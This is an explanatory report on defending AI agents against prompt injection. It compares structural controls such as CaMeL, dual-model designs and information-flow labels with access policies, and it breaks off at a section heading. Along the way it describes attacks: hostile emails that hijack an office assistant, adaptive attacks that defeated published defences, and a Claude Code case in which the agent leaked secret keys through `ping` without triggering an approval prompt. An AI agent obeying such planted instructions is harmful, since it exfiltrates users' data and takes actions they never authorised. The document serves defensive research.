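# Defending AI agents against prompt injection: structural controls and access policies

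## How prompt injection works and what the two kinds of control do

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, so the text it produces can trigger actions such as sending an email, deleting a file or transferring money. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, named the attack in 2022 after SQL injection, a much older way of breaking into databases. A successful injection makes a plain chatbot give a bad answer, but it makes an agent take an action with whatever permissions the user has granted. For that reason, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) classes prompt injection as a problem of authorisation rather than content.

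Most early defences trained the model to ignore planted instructions or used a second model to screen incoming text. A newer group of defences assumes that the model will sometimes follow planted instructions, and limits the consequences. These defences are of two kinds. A structural control determines which data can influence which of the agent's decisions. An access policy states which actions the agent may take, and ordinary software enforces it.

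### The agent loop

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, breaks an agent's work into six steps. Two are optional (looking things up in a reference database, and reasoning in writing before acting), and the rest form a loop. The model receives a system prompt from the developer and a request from the user. It then produces a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments. Software outside the model carries out the call. The result joins the context, the running text of everything the model has read so far, and the model runs again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model answers the user instead of making another tool call.

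For example, a user might ask an office assistant with access to their mailbox to "Summarise this week's emails on Project X and email the summary to the project lead named in the thread." The assistant has three tools. `read_emails` searches the mailbox and returns messages. `send_email` sends a message to any address. `create_mail_rule` sets up automatic handling of future mail, such as filing or forwarding.

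If nobody interferes, the loop runs three times. On the first pass, the model produces a call to `read_emails` with the search term "Project X" and a range of seven days, and the software adds, say, eleven messages to the context. On the second pass, the model finds the project lead's name and address in one of those messages, drafts a summary and produces a call to `send_email`. On the third pass, the context includes a confirmation from the mail server, and the model tells the user that the job is done.

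Two details of this run matter later. The model only produces text; other software turns that text into an action on the mail server, and could block the action instead. The address on the outgoing email came from the mailbox because the user asked for it to be taken from there.

Anyone who knows the user's address can put text into that mailbox. Emails are therefore untrusted data, as are web pages, shared documents and most tool results: an attacker could have written them. An injection that arrives this way, in content the agent reads while working, is indirect. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a group that spans Gray Swan (a security firm), several AI developers and the American and British government AI institutes, name emails, documents and code repositories as typical carriers. A direct injection arrives in the user's own turn, either because the user is the attacker or because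 somebody has tricked the user into pasting hostile text. (Wang and colleagues add a third route, through poisoned training data or reference databases.)

Indirect injection is harder for agents to resist than direct injection. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against direct injection and higher ones when the attack came through tools and external content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

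### Four injections into one task

Suppose an attacker sends the office worker an email with "Project X" in the subject line so that the search picks it up. The attacker can write the body to pursue any of several goals.

1. **Forward the inbox to an outsider.** The text tells the agent to gather recent emails on all subjects and send them to the attacker's address.
2. **Swap the recipient of the summary.** The agent writes an honest summary and sends it to the wrong person.
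3. **Falsify a figure in the summary.** The right person receives an email in which a budget of 40,000 has become 400,000.
4. **Create a permanent forwarding rule.** The agent calls `create_mail_rule`, and from then on every incoming message goes to the attacker as well.

These attacks vary widely in how far they depart from the user's request. Creating the forwarding rule requires a tool that the task doesn't need, and the rule's effect lasts for months after the task ends. Forwarding the inbox uses the expected tools on the wrong messages. Swapping the recipient changes only one argument of one tool call. Falsifying the figure changes only some characters in the body of an email that the user wanted sent, and leaves the tools and recipient unchanged.

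An attacker can swap the recipient without giving a command. "Maria has taken over as project lead, her address is below" is a false statement, as is a wrong budget figure, and legitimate emails often contain similar statements that are true. A defence that looks for text resembling instructions would miss both.

### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

SQL injection had the same cause. A website might look up customers by inserting whatever the visitor types into a database command written in SQL, such as one that means "find the customer whose name is '...'". A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL ends the name early, and the database executes the rest.

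Parameterised queries fixed SQL injection after attempts to recognise malicious input had failed. The programmer sends the command with a blank where the name goes, and the database parses the command and fixes its structure. The visitor's input goes into the blank only after that, so the database treats it as a name even if it reads like a command to delete the customer table. Narisetty and colleagues find that structural fixes also succeeded where detection failed against other attacks in which data ends up controlling a program, including buffer overflows and cross-site scripting (attacker text that a browser runs as part of a web page).

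A language model has no separate slot for data. SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, but English has no grammar that could reliably separate the two. The system prompt, the user's request and the eleven emails all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it computes with. Developers put markers between the parts, but the markers are also text, and Wang and colleagues point out that untrusted input in the sequence can imitate trusted input. Training makes this worse in a way, because a useful model follows instructions wherever they appear. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found no usable separation between instructions and data in current models, and no reliable way to create one by prompting or further training.

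Google's security researchers also concede that current models provide no rigorous separation between the parts of a prompt. Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*, reviews a paper in which Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive make this concession shortly after advising developers to keep trusted and untrusted parts of a prompt clearly distinct. Willison objects that developers cannot follow this advice, and treats the concession as an admission of this.

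Even a perfect separator would solve only part of the problem, because the user in the example wants the emails to determine who receives the summary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, observes more generally that agents routinely have to follow instructions they encounter during a task, for instance in tool descriptions or add-on skills. Some mechanism then has to decide when following them is safe, and the paper calls for a deterministic one, which always gives the same verdict for the same input.

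### What training and detection achieve

For a while, many papers reported that model-level defences had cut attack success rates (the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal) to close to zero. These results were misleading because researchers had mostly tested against fixed lists of known injections, or with generic search methods that did not take the defence into account.

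In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences using attacks adapted to how each one worked. The automated attacks repeatedly generated candidate injections, scored how close each came to the goal, and used the best to write the next batch. The team also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the twelve defences.

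Ten of the twelve defences concern prompt injection. (The other two target jailbreaks, where users try to get forbidden content out of a model for themselves.) They fall into four groups, and none of the four held up:

- *Prompting.* Spotlighting marks off parts of the prompt by how far they can be trusted, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. With the benchmark's stock attacks, success was as low as 1%. With adaptive ones it rose above 95% for both.
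- *Training.* MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of injections, went from 2% to 96%.
- *Filtering.* Three of four detectors let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks. The fourth, PIGuard, did best of all and still let through 71%.
- *Secret checks.* MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. Attackers who knew this wrote injections that switched themselves off whenever the agent was only summarising, and got through 95% of the time.

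One injection that got past a detector said that company policy required staff to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain tracking file. This looks like a routine office instruction, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block a lot of real mail.

There are good reasons not to read too much into these results. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, for the detectors, a live readout of the detector's confidence, which a stranger sending emails would not have. They tested models from 2025, and they warn against comparing defences by these numbers because the test conditions varied. They also acknowledge that detectors stop unsophisticated attacks using few resources.

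Models have improved a lot since. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 resisted prompt injection better than its rivals. Even so, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks succeeded against it 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. In February 2026, the next version, Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with extra safeguards, according to VentureBeat.

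The figures for Opus 5, from July 2026, belong to a different era. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives results on a benchmark of indirect injections that counts an attack as successful if any of up to 15 attempts works:

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
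| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no injection attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 test scenarios in Anthropic's own browser software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, shows that model matching or outperforming Opus 5 on every injection test in the card.

Even if each attempt rarely succeeds, attackers can try again. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For Opus 5, 0.2% per attempt gives about 3% over 15 attempts, a little more than the measured 2.0%. For Opus 4.5, the formula gives 38% at ten attempts and 99% at a hundred, against measured values of 33.6% and 63%. Real attempts are not independent (presumably some scenarios resist everything the attacker tries),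 so the actual success rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts. It still rises, though, and the design sets no upper limit on it.

An attacker can also target many agents. If each agent has a 0.2% chance of obeying an injection as good as those in the benchmark, sending it to 100,000 agents would succeed about 200 times on average. Even if no attack succeeds in 129 test scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as roughly 2.3% at 95% confidence, and that bound assumes future attackers resemble those in the test. OpenAI has said that injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

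A 0.2% attack success rate may be fine for an agent that drafts restaurant bookings. But if an agent can set a rule that silently forwards mail from a company mailbox, a defender would want a guarantee that certain actions cannot happen, and no measured rate can provide one.

### Controls outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats a newly downloaded program. The operating system controls what the program can reach, without relying on it to behave well. The component that does this is called a reference monitor, an idea from the 1970s. It checks every action against a policy and allows or rejects it. In the agent loop, it naturally sits between the model's tool call and the software that would carry out the call.

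A reference monitor must meet three requirements, each easy to miss in practice. It must check every action, because if the office assistant could also send mail through an unchecked web browser, the check on `send_email` would be of little use. It must be out of reach of whatever it checks, so the policy cannot be in a file the agent can edit. And it must be small enough for people to verify. This last requirement is a reason not to use another language model as the judge, since that model would also be vulnerable to injection.

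The classic principle for an access policy is least privilege, which means granting only the permissions that the task needs. The Project X task needs `read_emails` and `send_email`. It does not need `create_mail_rule`, and an agent without that tool cannot create a forwarding rule even if an attacker has fooled it. Least privilege is simple to apply to a phone app, which does the same few things every day and can ask for its permissions at installation. Much of the difficulty with access policies for agents arises because an agent gets a new job with every request, in ordinary language, so the right set of permissions changes each time.

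Ordinary permission checks miss injections because the injected agent is a confused deputy, the computer security term for a program tricked into misusing its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. In the textbook case, a compiler has permission to write to a company's billing file. A customer without that permission tells the compiler to save its output there, and the compiler overwrites the bills. Similarly, an attacker using prompt injection has no access to the mailbox, but the agent does. When the agent sends the mail server the request to forward everything, the request is valid because it comes from an authorised account.

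A prompt injection attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sent secret keys to an attacker's server without any program exceeding its permissions. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran `ping`, a utility that tests network connections, without asking. Following instructions hidden in a code file, the agent read the keys and passed them to `ping` as part of a web address. When the computer tried to look up the address, the lookup sent the keys to the attacker's server.

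That case is one of eleven real attacks that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyzes. In all eleven, information flowed somewhere it should not have, and in at least six, the agent also had more privilege than its task required. The two families of control roughly correspond to these two faults.

A structural control limits what can influence an agent's decisions. For example, a developer might have one model write the complete plan (search, summarise, send) from the user's request before the agent opens any email. Emails then can't add steps to the plan, such as creating the forwarding rule or forwarding the inbox. An access policy limits which tool calls the agent can make, regardless of how the model came to produce them. Two examples are "this agent may not create mail rules" and "this agent may send only to addresses inside the company".

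The two kinds of control can fail differently against the recipient swap. An attacker can't change the plan, but the plan still takes the project lead's address from the thread, so an attacker who lies about the lead receives the summary. The company-only rule stops that attacker, unless the attacker is a colleague. Neither control stops the falsified budget figure.

Real systems mix the two kinds of control, often within a single rule. In the Google paper that Willison reviews, a policy engine intercepts each action the agent attempts. One example rule blocks emails to outsiders if the agent has just processed data from a source known to be suspicious, unless the user approves. The rule governs a tool call, as an access policy does, but its condition depends on structural information about where the agent's data came from, which such systems often record as a label on the data. Google then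 adds a second layer of trained models and classifiers. Willison has trouble seeing what a layer without guarantees contributes, while Narisetty and colleagues consider such layers useful as long as nobody relies on them alone. Their view looks better now that attacks on the best model succeed in well below 1% of attempts, because fewer attacks then reach the policy engine, including those it has no rule for.

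### How researchers measure a defence

Most of the evidence on these controls comes from one benchmark, AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a team chat, a bank and a travel agency, and gives the agent tools for each and 97 user tasks to complete. Each of its 629 security cases pairs a user task with an attacker's goal and plants an injection in data that the agent will read during the task. A program then inspects the simulated environment to see what the agent did.

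The two resulting measures are the attack success rate and utility, which is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes. Researchers usually report utility both with and without an attack under way. Neither measure means much alone. For example, an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%, but its utility is also 0%.

The user's task and the attacker's can also succeed or fail independently. If the office assistant sends a correct summary to the project lead and then sets up the forwarding rule, both count as done. The user got what they asked for, so they have no reason to check what else the assistant did.

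AgentDojo's injections are a fixed set, so a low attack success rate against them is weak evidence that a defense works. Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate against Spotlighting from about 1% to above 95% on AgentDojo, using the same simulated tools but better attacks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of the strong results for controls outside the model also rest on fixed attacks. They expect these controls to be harder to defeat, because an attacker who fools the model still needs the tool call to satisfy a policy, but few people have yet attacked them with the same determination.

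## Keeping untrusted text out of the agent's planning

In an ordinary agent loop, which researchers call reactive, the model chooses each tool call after reading everything in its context, including emails from strangers. One remedy is to choose the tool calls before the model reads any of those emails. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs that separate these choices from untrusted text to different degrees. All six follow the rule that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can follow this rule reliably, so each design gives up the ability to do some tasks.

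### Control flow and data flow

Programmers distinguish a program's control flow (which operations it runs, and in what order) from its data flow (the values that pass between them). *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to agents. An agent has control-flow integrity if the planner alone determines which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. It has data-flow security if untrusted data cannot manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that determine which branch runs.

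In the Project X example, forwarding the inbox and creating a mail rule are attacks on control flow, because both need tool calls that the user's request does not. Swapping the recipient and falsifying the budget figure are attacks on data flow. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) compares hijacking an agent's control flow to running arbitrary code on somebody's computer. Manipulating its data is more like changing one variable in a program that otherwise runs as written. This usually does less harm, but it can still be serious if the variable holds the address that a confidential report will be sent to.

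### Action selectors and fixed plans

The action selector is the most restrictive of the six designs. The developer writes a list of permitted actions, and the model only matches the user's request to one of them. A shop's chatbot might offer a link to the customer's last order or directions to the page for changing a password. Ordinary software carries out the action and shows the user the result. An injection in the result can't do anything, because no model reads it. But this design rules out most of what people want agents for. It could not handle the Project X task, since a model has to read the emails to summarise them.

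Plan-then-execute lets the model see the results of its calls, but only after it has read the user's request and written a fixed list of calls for the software to run. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the model plans one call to read today's calendar and another to email John Doe's address, with the body left blank until the calendar entries arrive. An attacker who has planted text in a calendar entry can rewrite the whole body, but can't add a third call or change the address.

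The protection depends on how much the plan fixes in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that commits to two standard commands, `find` and `mv`. An injection could still make it search for sensitive files and put them on a public network drive. Similarly, a Project X plan that only listed `read_emails` and `send_email` as permitted tools would let an attacker forward the whole inbox. To prevent that, the plan must also fix the number of calls and the search term.

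Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, add that the agent should have each tool only during the step that needs it. If one step adds up costs with a calculator and the next emails the total, the agent should be unable to send email while it is calculating. They also allow a reactive agent to carry out the individual steps and choose its own calls as it goes, but this weakens the protection. Piet and colleagues point out that a high-level plan still allows injections if a model decides how to carry out each step while reading a live web page.

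The timing of tool removal also matters. If software takes away an agent's sending tool only after the agent has read a hostile email, the agent may already have sent out private data from its memory. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the reference agent doesn't. Dongol proves that any plan is secure in this sense if the software removes every tool an injection could call by the time of the first untrusted read and never gives one back. The main condition is that each injection triggers only one call. This approach doesn't help with Project X, where the assistant has to send an email after reading the thread. The criterion also doesn't measure usefulness, so an agent that can't call any tools passes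 it.

Plan-then-execute can't handle tasks whose steps are in the untrusted data. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to find an email from the user's boss and do whatever it says. The agent can't plan those steps before it reads the email.

### One isolated model per document

With plan-then-execute, one hostile document can still affect everything the model writes afterwards. The map-reduce pattern avoids this by giving each document to a separate copy of the model. The copies have no tools that could do harm, and each may return only a value in a fixed format, such as a yes or no, a number or a category. Software then combines the values, sometimes with the help of another model that sees nothing else from the documents.

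Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate copy of the model checks whether each file contains an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file sent to accounts, but could have done the same with a real invoice. The hostile file can't affect how the agent treats any other file.

This works well for sorting, filtering and scoring, but not for tasks that need free text from the documents, such as summarizing eleven emails.

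### The dual-model pattern

Free text can contain another injection, so a planner that must stay free of untrusted data cannot read it. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a design in which the planner uses such text without reading it. It has three components:

- The *privileged model* reads the user's request and calls tools, but never sees untrusted data.
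- The *quarantined model* reads untrusted data but has no tools.
- The *controller*, which is ordinary software, stores every piece of untrusted text as a named variable and shows the privileged model only the name.

For the Project X task, the privileged model would produce a program of four lines:

```
$EMAILS  = read_emails("Project X", days=7)
$SUMMARY = ask_quarantined("Summarise these emails", $EMAILS)
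$LEAD    = ask_quarantined("Find the project lead's address", $EMAILS)
send_email(to=$LEAD, subject="Project X this week", body=$SUMMARY)
```

The program runs as follows:

1. The controller searches the mailbox and stores the eleven messages as `$EMAILS`. It tells the privileged model that the step has finished, but doesn't show it the messages.
2. The controller inserts the messages into a prompt for the quarantined model, and stores the reply as `$SUMMARY`.
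3. The controller obtains the project lead's address in the same way and stores it as `$LEAD`.
4. The privileged model requests an email to `$LEAD` with the body `$SUMMARY`. Only at this point does the controller replace the names with their values, and it passes the completed call to the mail server.

Suppose one of the eleven messages contains an instruction to create a forwarding rule, and the quarantined model follows it. The model can only produce text. Even if it writes a valid call to `create_mail_rule`, the controller treats the call as part of the summary, and the project lead receives an email with a strange line in it. None of the program's four lines creates a mail rule, and the privileged model won't add one because it hasn't read the message containing the instruction.

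An instruction to forward the inbox also fails, because the program searches the mailbox only for "Project X", a term the privileged model took from the user's request. The quarantined model never receives the other emails, so it can't reveal them.

The two attacks on data flow still work, because the address and the budget figure both come from the quarantined model.

Willison allows one exception to the rule that the privileged model never sees the quarantined model's output. If the output must be one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can check it against the set and then pass it to the privileged model. For instance, the assistant could mark its email as urgent if the quarantined model classes the project as "delayed". An attacker might be able to change the category, but can't put an instruction in it.

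In Dongol's formal version of the pattern, an injection can only corrupt an answer. But the corrupted answer can depend on anything in the query, including secrets, so it is sensible to give the quarantined model only the data that each question needs.

The pattern rules out few tasks that a fixed plan would allow, but it is hard to build. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad", partly because developers could accidentally let untrusted text reach the privileged model whenever they add a feature, and one such mistake would undo the protection. The pattern also does not protect against direct injections.

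### Whole programs and shorter contexts

In Willison's version, the privileged model can give its instructions one at a time, whereas in the code-then-execute pattern it writes the whole program before any of it runs. The program can include loops and branches to handle things the model doesn't know in advance, such as how many people need an email. Untrusted data may determine which branch the program takes, but it can't add a new branch.

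If the program is fixed, though, the model can no longer change course when it sees a result. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that answers questions from a database. A reactive version can try another query if the first result doesn't answer the question.

Context minimisation addresses a different threat, injections in the user's own message. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add text meant to make it offer a huge discount. The model first turns the message into a database query for current offers. The software then deletes the message from the context, and the model writes its reply from the query results alone. This prevents the injected text from affecting the reply, but it also loses any other details that the query left out. It would do little for the Project X task, where the danger comes from the emails.

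### CaMeL

The best-known code-then-execute system is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Debenedetti, who also led the work on AgentDojo, and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere released it in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that CaMeL fixes a flaw in the dual-model pattern. In that pattern, the privileged model uses whatever address the quarantined model returns without seeing it, which lets the recipient swap succeed.

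CaMeL's privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches a label, called a capability, to each value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values it computed from which others, so an address extracted from an untrusted email counts as untrusted too. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' labels against the policy for that tool.

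In the Project X task, the program could be much the same four lines, but the interpreter would check the last line before sending anything. A typical policy would allow the email if the user already trusts the address, and otherwise ask the user. The real project lead is probably in the user's contacts and would receive the summary at once. The interpreter would ask the user before sending to an attacker's address, but this check would not catch the false budget figure.

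The policies can be short. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) reproduces a simplified CaMeL policy, a few lines of code long, that allows a calendar event if all the attendees are trusted. But somebody has to write a policy for each tool and keep it up to date. Willison doubts that ordinary users could do this, because he found permission systems difficult even after two decades of work on application security.

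CaMeL can also improve privacy. Extracting an address from an email is easier than writing a program, so a small quarantined model on the user's own computer could do it. The company that runs the larger privileged model would then see the user's requests but not their emails.

According to published results collected by Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections that CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

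A loss of seven percentage points is small, but AgentDojo favours fixed plans. By Xiang and colleagues' count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy. Researchers have since retested CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark with harder and more changeable tasks. The security result depends less on the benchmark, because no injection can add a call to the program if the interpreter works correctly.

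### Choosing a pattern for an email assistant

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their patterns to ten applications, including an email and calendar assistant much like the one in the Project X example. A designer would first consider who might attack it. Because the assistant has the same permissions as its user, the user gains nothing by injecting instructions. The danger comes from other people's emails and calendar invitations, so context minimisation isn't needed.

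Next, the designer would ask whether untrusted text ever needs to determine which steps the assistant takes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this is very unlikely for an assistant of this kind, so fixing the steps in advance should have little downside. But the plan must be flexible enough for requests like one of their samples, "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week." The assistant can't know who the regular collaborators are until it has looked at recent meetings and emails, so the plan has to be written as something like a program with a loop rather than a flat list of calls.

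A harder request is to reply to an email with the information that the sender wants, based on the user's recent emails. The assistant always reads the email, searches the mailbox and sends a reply, but the sender determines what it searches for. Hidden text in the email could make the assistant look up something confidential and encode it in the reply with invisible characters, and every call would still be part of the plan. The dual-model pattern doesn't prevent this either, because the quarantined model drafts the reply and has the confidential material in its prompt.

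The designer could therefore have the user confirm each outgoing email, which is easy on a desktop computer but tedious through a voice interface. Emails to colleagues are risky too, even though the data would stay inside the organisation. An attacker could have the assistant ask a colleague to approve a security-sensitive action, and the request would appear to come from the user. Confirmation fails if the user can't see what is hidden in the text. Software could strip out non-printing characters, but it would miss a leak in ordinary words.

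Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns because they expect no single one to be enough for every threat. A reasonable combination for this assistant would be a program written in advance, a quarantined model to read the emails, and confirmation before anything leaves the mailbox. Replying to strangers with information from the mailbox is risky enough that a cautious designer might leave that feature out.

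The same approach limits a coding agent much more, because the agent has to learn from documentation and code that strangers wrote. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, a quarantined model reduces this material to a strictly formatted list of available functions, with names limited to, say, 30 characters. An injection is unlikely to get through in this format, but the agent also loses the explanations and examples that make documentation much more useful.

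### Agents that operate a screen

An agent can easily plan a call to `send_email` because the call always does the same kind of thing. Some agents operate a computer through its screen, using calls such as `click(x, y)`. Depending on what is at that point, a click might log in, delete data or open a malicious website. These agents normally look at a new screenshot before each action, so untrusted content on the screen reaches the model just as it chooses what to do.

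Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents. Their planner writes a complete program before the agent takes any screenshots, with branches for the situations it expects. When the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. A second quarantined call answers a yes-or-no question about the description, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the program branches accordingly. The vision model also finds the coordinates for each click.

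Programs for tasks on a screen are far longer than those for agents with named tools. They average 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL programs on AgentDojo. About half of each screen-task plan consists of fallbacks that don't run.

The team tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks in real applications. It reports keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. On the 109 tasks in the set for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the protected agent solved 57% within five attempts and 28% on the first. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. An alternative design, which consults the planner again at every step but hides the untrusted results from it, used 29.6 times as many.

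Performance depended mostly on the planner. On a set of 60 tasks, three very different vision models gave success rates between 65% and 68% over five attempts. Planning models have improved a lot since these tests, so the same design would probably do better now. The remaining weakness is in the data flow, where an advertisement that imitates a cookie banner can steer the program into clicking on it.

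### Programs for websites

Piet and colleagues argue that web agents should plan in named operations, such as adding a product to a basket, instead of clicks. Many websites already use such operations behind the page to carry out user actions, and an agent could call them directly. The team analysed WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites including a shop and a forum, and found that a fixed program could complete 81% of the tasks without any model running alongside it. The other 19% would need a model to interpret text, but not to choose actions. This analysis assumes that every site offers a complete and trustworthy set of operations, but few do.

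Chow and colleagues, many of whom also worked on that analysis, then built such an agent, called Baya. They had to assemble the operations for each site by hand. The forum, for example, offered only 16, enough for about a third of its tasks, so the team wrote scripts that operate the browser for the missing ones. They compared Baya with two reactive agents, one limited to the browser and one that could also use the sites' operations:

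| Agent | Tasks completed | Injections that influenced the agent | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | $0.70 | 327 s |
| Reactive, browser and operations | 66.7% | 16.2% | $0.34 | 87 s |
| Reactive, browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | $0.16 | 60 s |

The reactive agent with access to named operations still followed injections, so named operations don't provide the protection by themselves. The agent also has to choose them before it reads the page. (The percentages for injections count any visible influence on the agent's behaviour. Attackers rarely achieved their whole goal even against the reactive agents, and never in more than 5.6% of cases for any combination of agent, model and site.)

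Surprisingly, the more restricted agent also completed more tasks. Chow and colleagues suggest that models are good at writing complete programs, and that a reactive agent has more opportunities to go wrong. But in the security tests on the forum, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, Baya completed 61.1% of the users' tasks while the reactive agent with access to operations completed 91.7%. Some tasks are also simpler to do through the page. A person can repeat an order by clicking "Reorder", whereas Baya's program has to find the old order, create a basket, add the item, enter the shipping and billing details, and submit it.

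### Changing the plan safely

Xiang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, object that fixed plans break for harmless reasons, such as a missing software package or an outdated operation. For some tasks, nobody can write the plan in advance. A programmer debugging code, for example, doesn't know which files they will need to open. Xiang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents must be able to replan, and that the hard part is distinguishing legitimate changes of plan from those an attacker has induced.

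Baya allows replanning only when its program fails. The planner then receives the old program and an error message, and can rewrite the program up to three times. The message may identify a missing required field, such as `quantity`, but it must not repeat any content from the website, such as a product description or a username. This depends on the people who build the operations keeping website content out of every error message. Chow and colleagues exclude from their threat model any operation that copies such content into its errors.

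Xiang and colleagues would go further and let a model judge whether a proposed change of plan is malicious. They would show it only short, structured information and have it answer one narrow question. This leaves attackers far fewer ways to manipulate the model, but the decision still depends on a model that could be wrong.

Google uses a similar idea in Chrome's browsing agent. The planner reads web pages and chooses each action as it goes, so injections can reach it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks each proposed action against the user's goal and can veto it. The critic sees only metadata about the action, never the page. Parker names the dual-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations. Unlike CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the planner, Chrome keeps it away from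 the model that checks the planner. As a result, Chrome's agent can work on websites that nobody has prepared for it and can change its plan at any time. But it relies on a model's judgement where CaMeL uses a fixed program, and the metadata describes actions chosen by a planner that an attacker may already have influenced.

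## Labelling data by origin and checking the labels before each action

An agent that follows a fixed program can react only in ways written into the program. Information-flow control, the general method behind CaMeL's labels, can also be used with an agent that chooses its steps as it goes, restricting those steps according to what the agent has read. Computer scientists worked out the method for ordinary programs in the 1970s. Microsoft researchers adapted it to agents in FIDES, a system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025).

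Unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner can open an email halfway through a task and change its plan. The email's label then applies to everything the planner does next, and some tools become unavailable.

### Two labels and the rule for combining them

FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which is the set of people who may read the data. For an email, Costa and colleagues take this set to be the sender and the recipients.

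Anything derived from several pieces of data gets the join of their labels, written ⊔. This is the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as each of the originals. For integrity, one untrusted ingredient is enough to make the result untrusted:

T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U

For reader sets, the join is the intersection. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. The readers of a summary of both are

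{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A has no right to see the second document and D has no right to see the first, so the summary could reveal something to either of them. B and C could already read both.

Labels that combine in this way form a lattice, which here means an ordered set in which any two labels have a join. Joining labels can remove readers or trust but never add either. An agent therefore can't make a stranger's text trustworthy by mixing it with the user's own notes.

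The rule is easy to apply when a program adds two numbers, but it is much cruder for a language model, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced which parts of the output. FIDES assumes that the whole context influenced the whole output, so the output gets the join of all the labels in the context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns of "label explosion", where every piece of data ends up with the labels of every source and the labels stop being useful. One possible remedy is to remove parts of the context and see whether the agent's actions change. Costa and colleagues cite a related method that finds the messages a response depends on and regenerates the response from those alone, but FIDES doesn't use it.

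### How reading an email limits the agent

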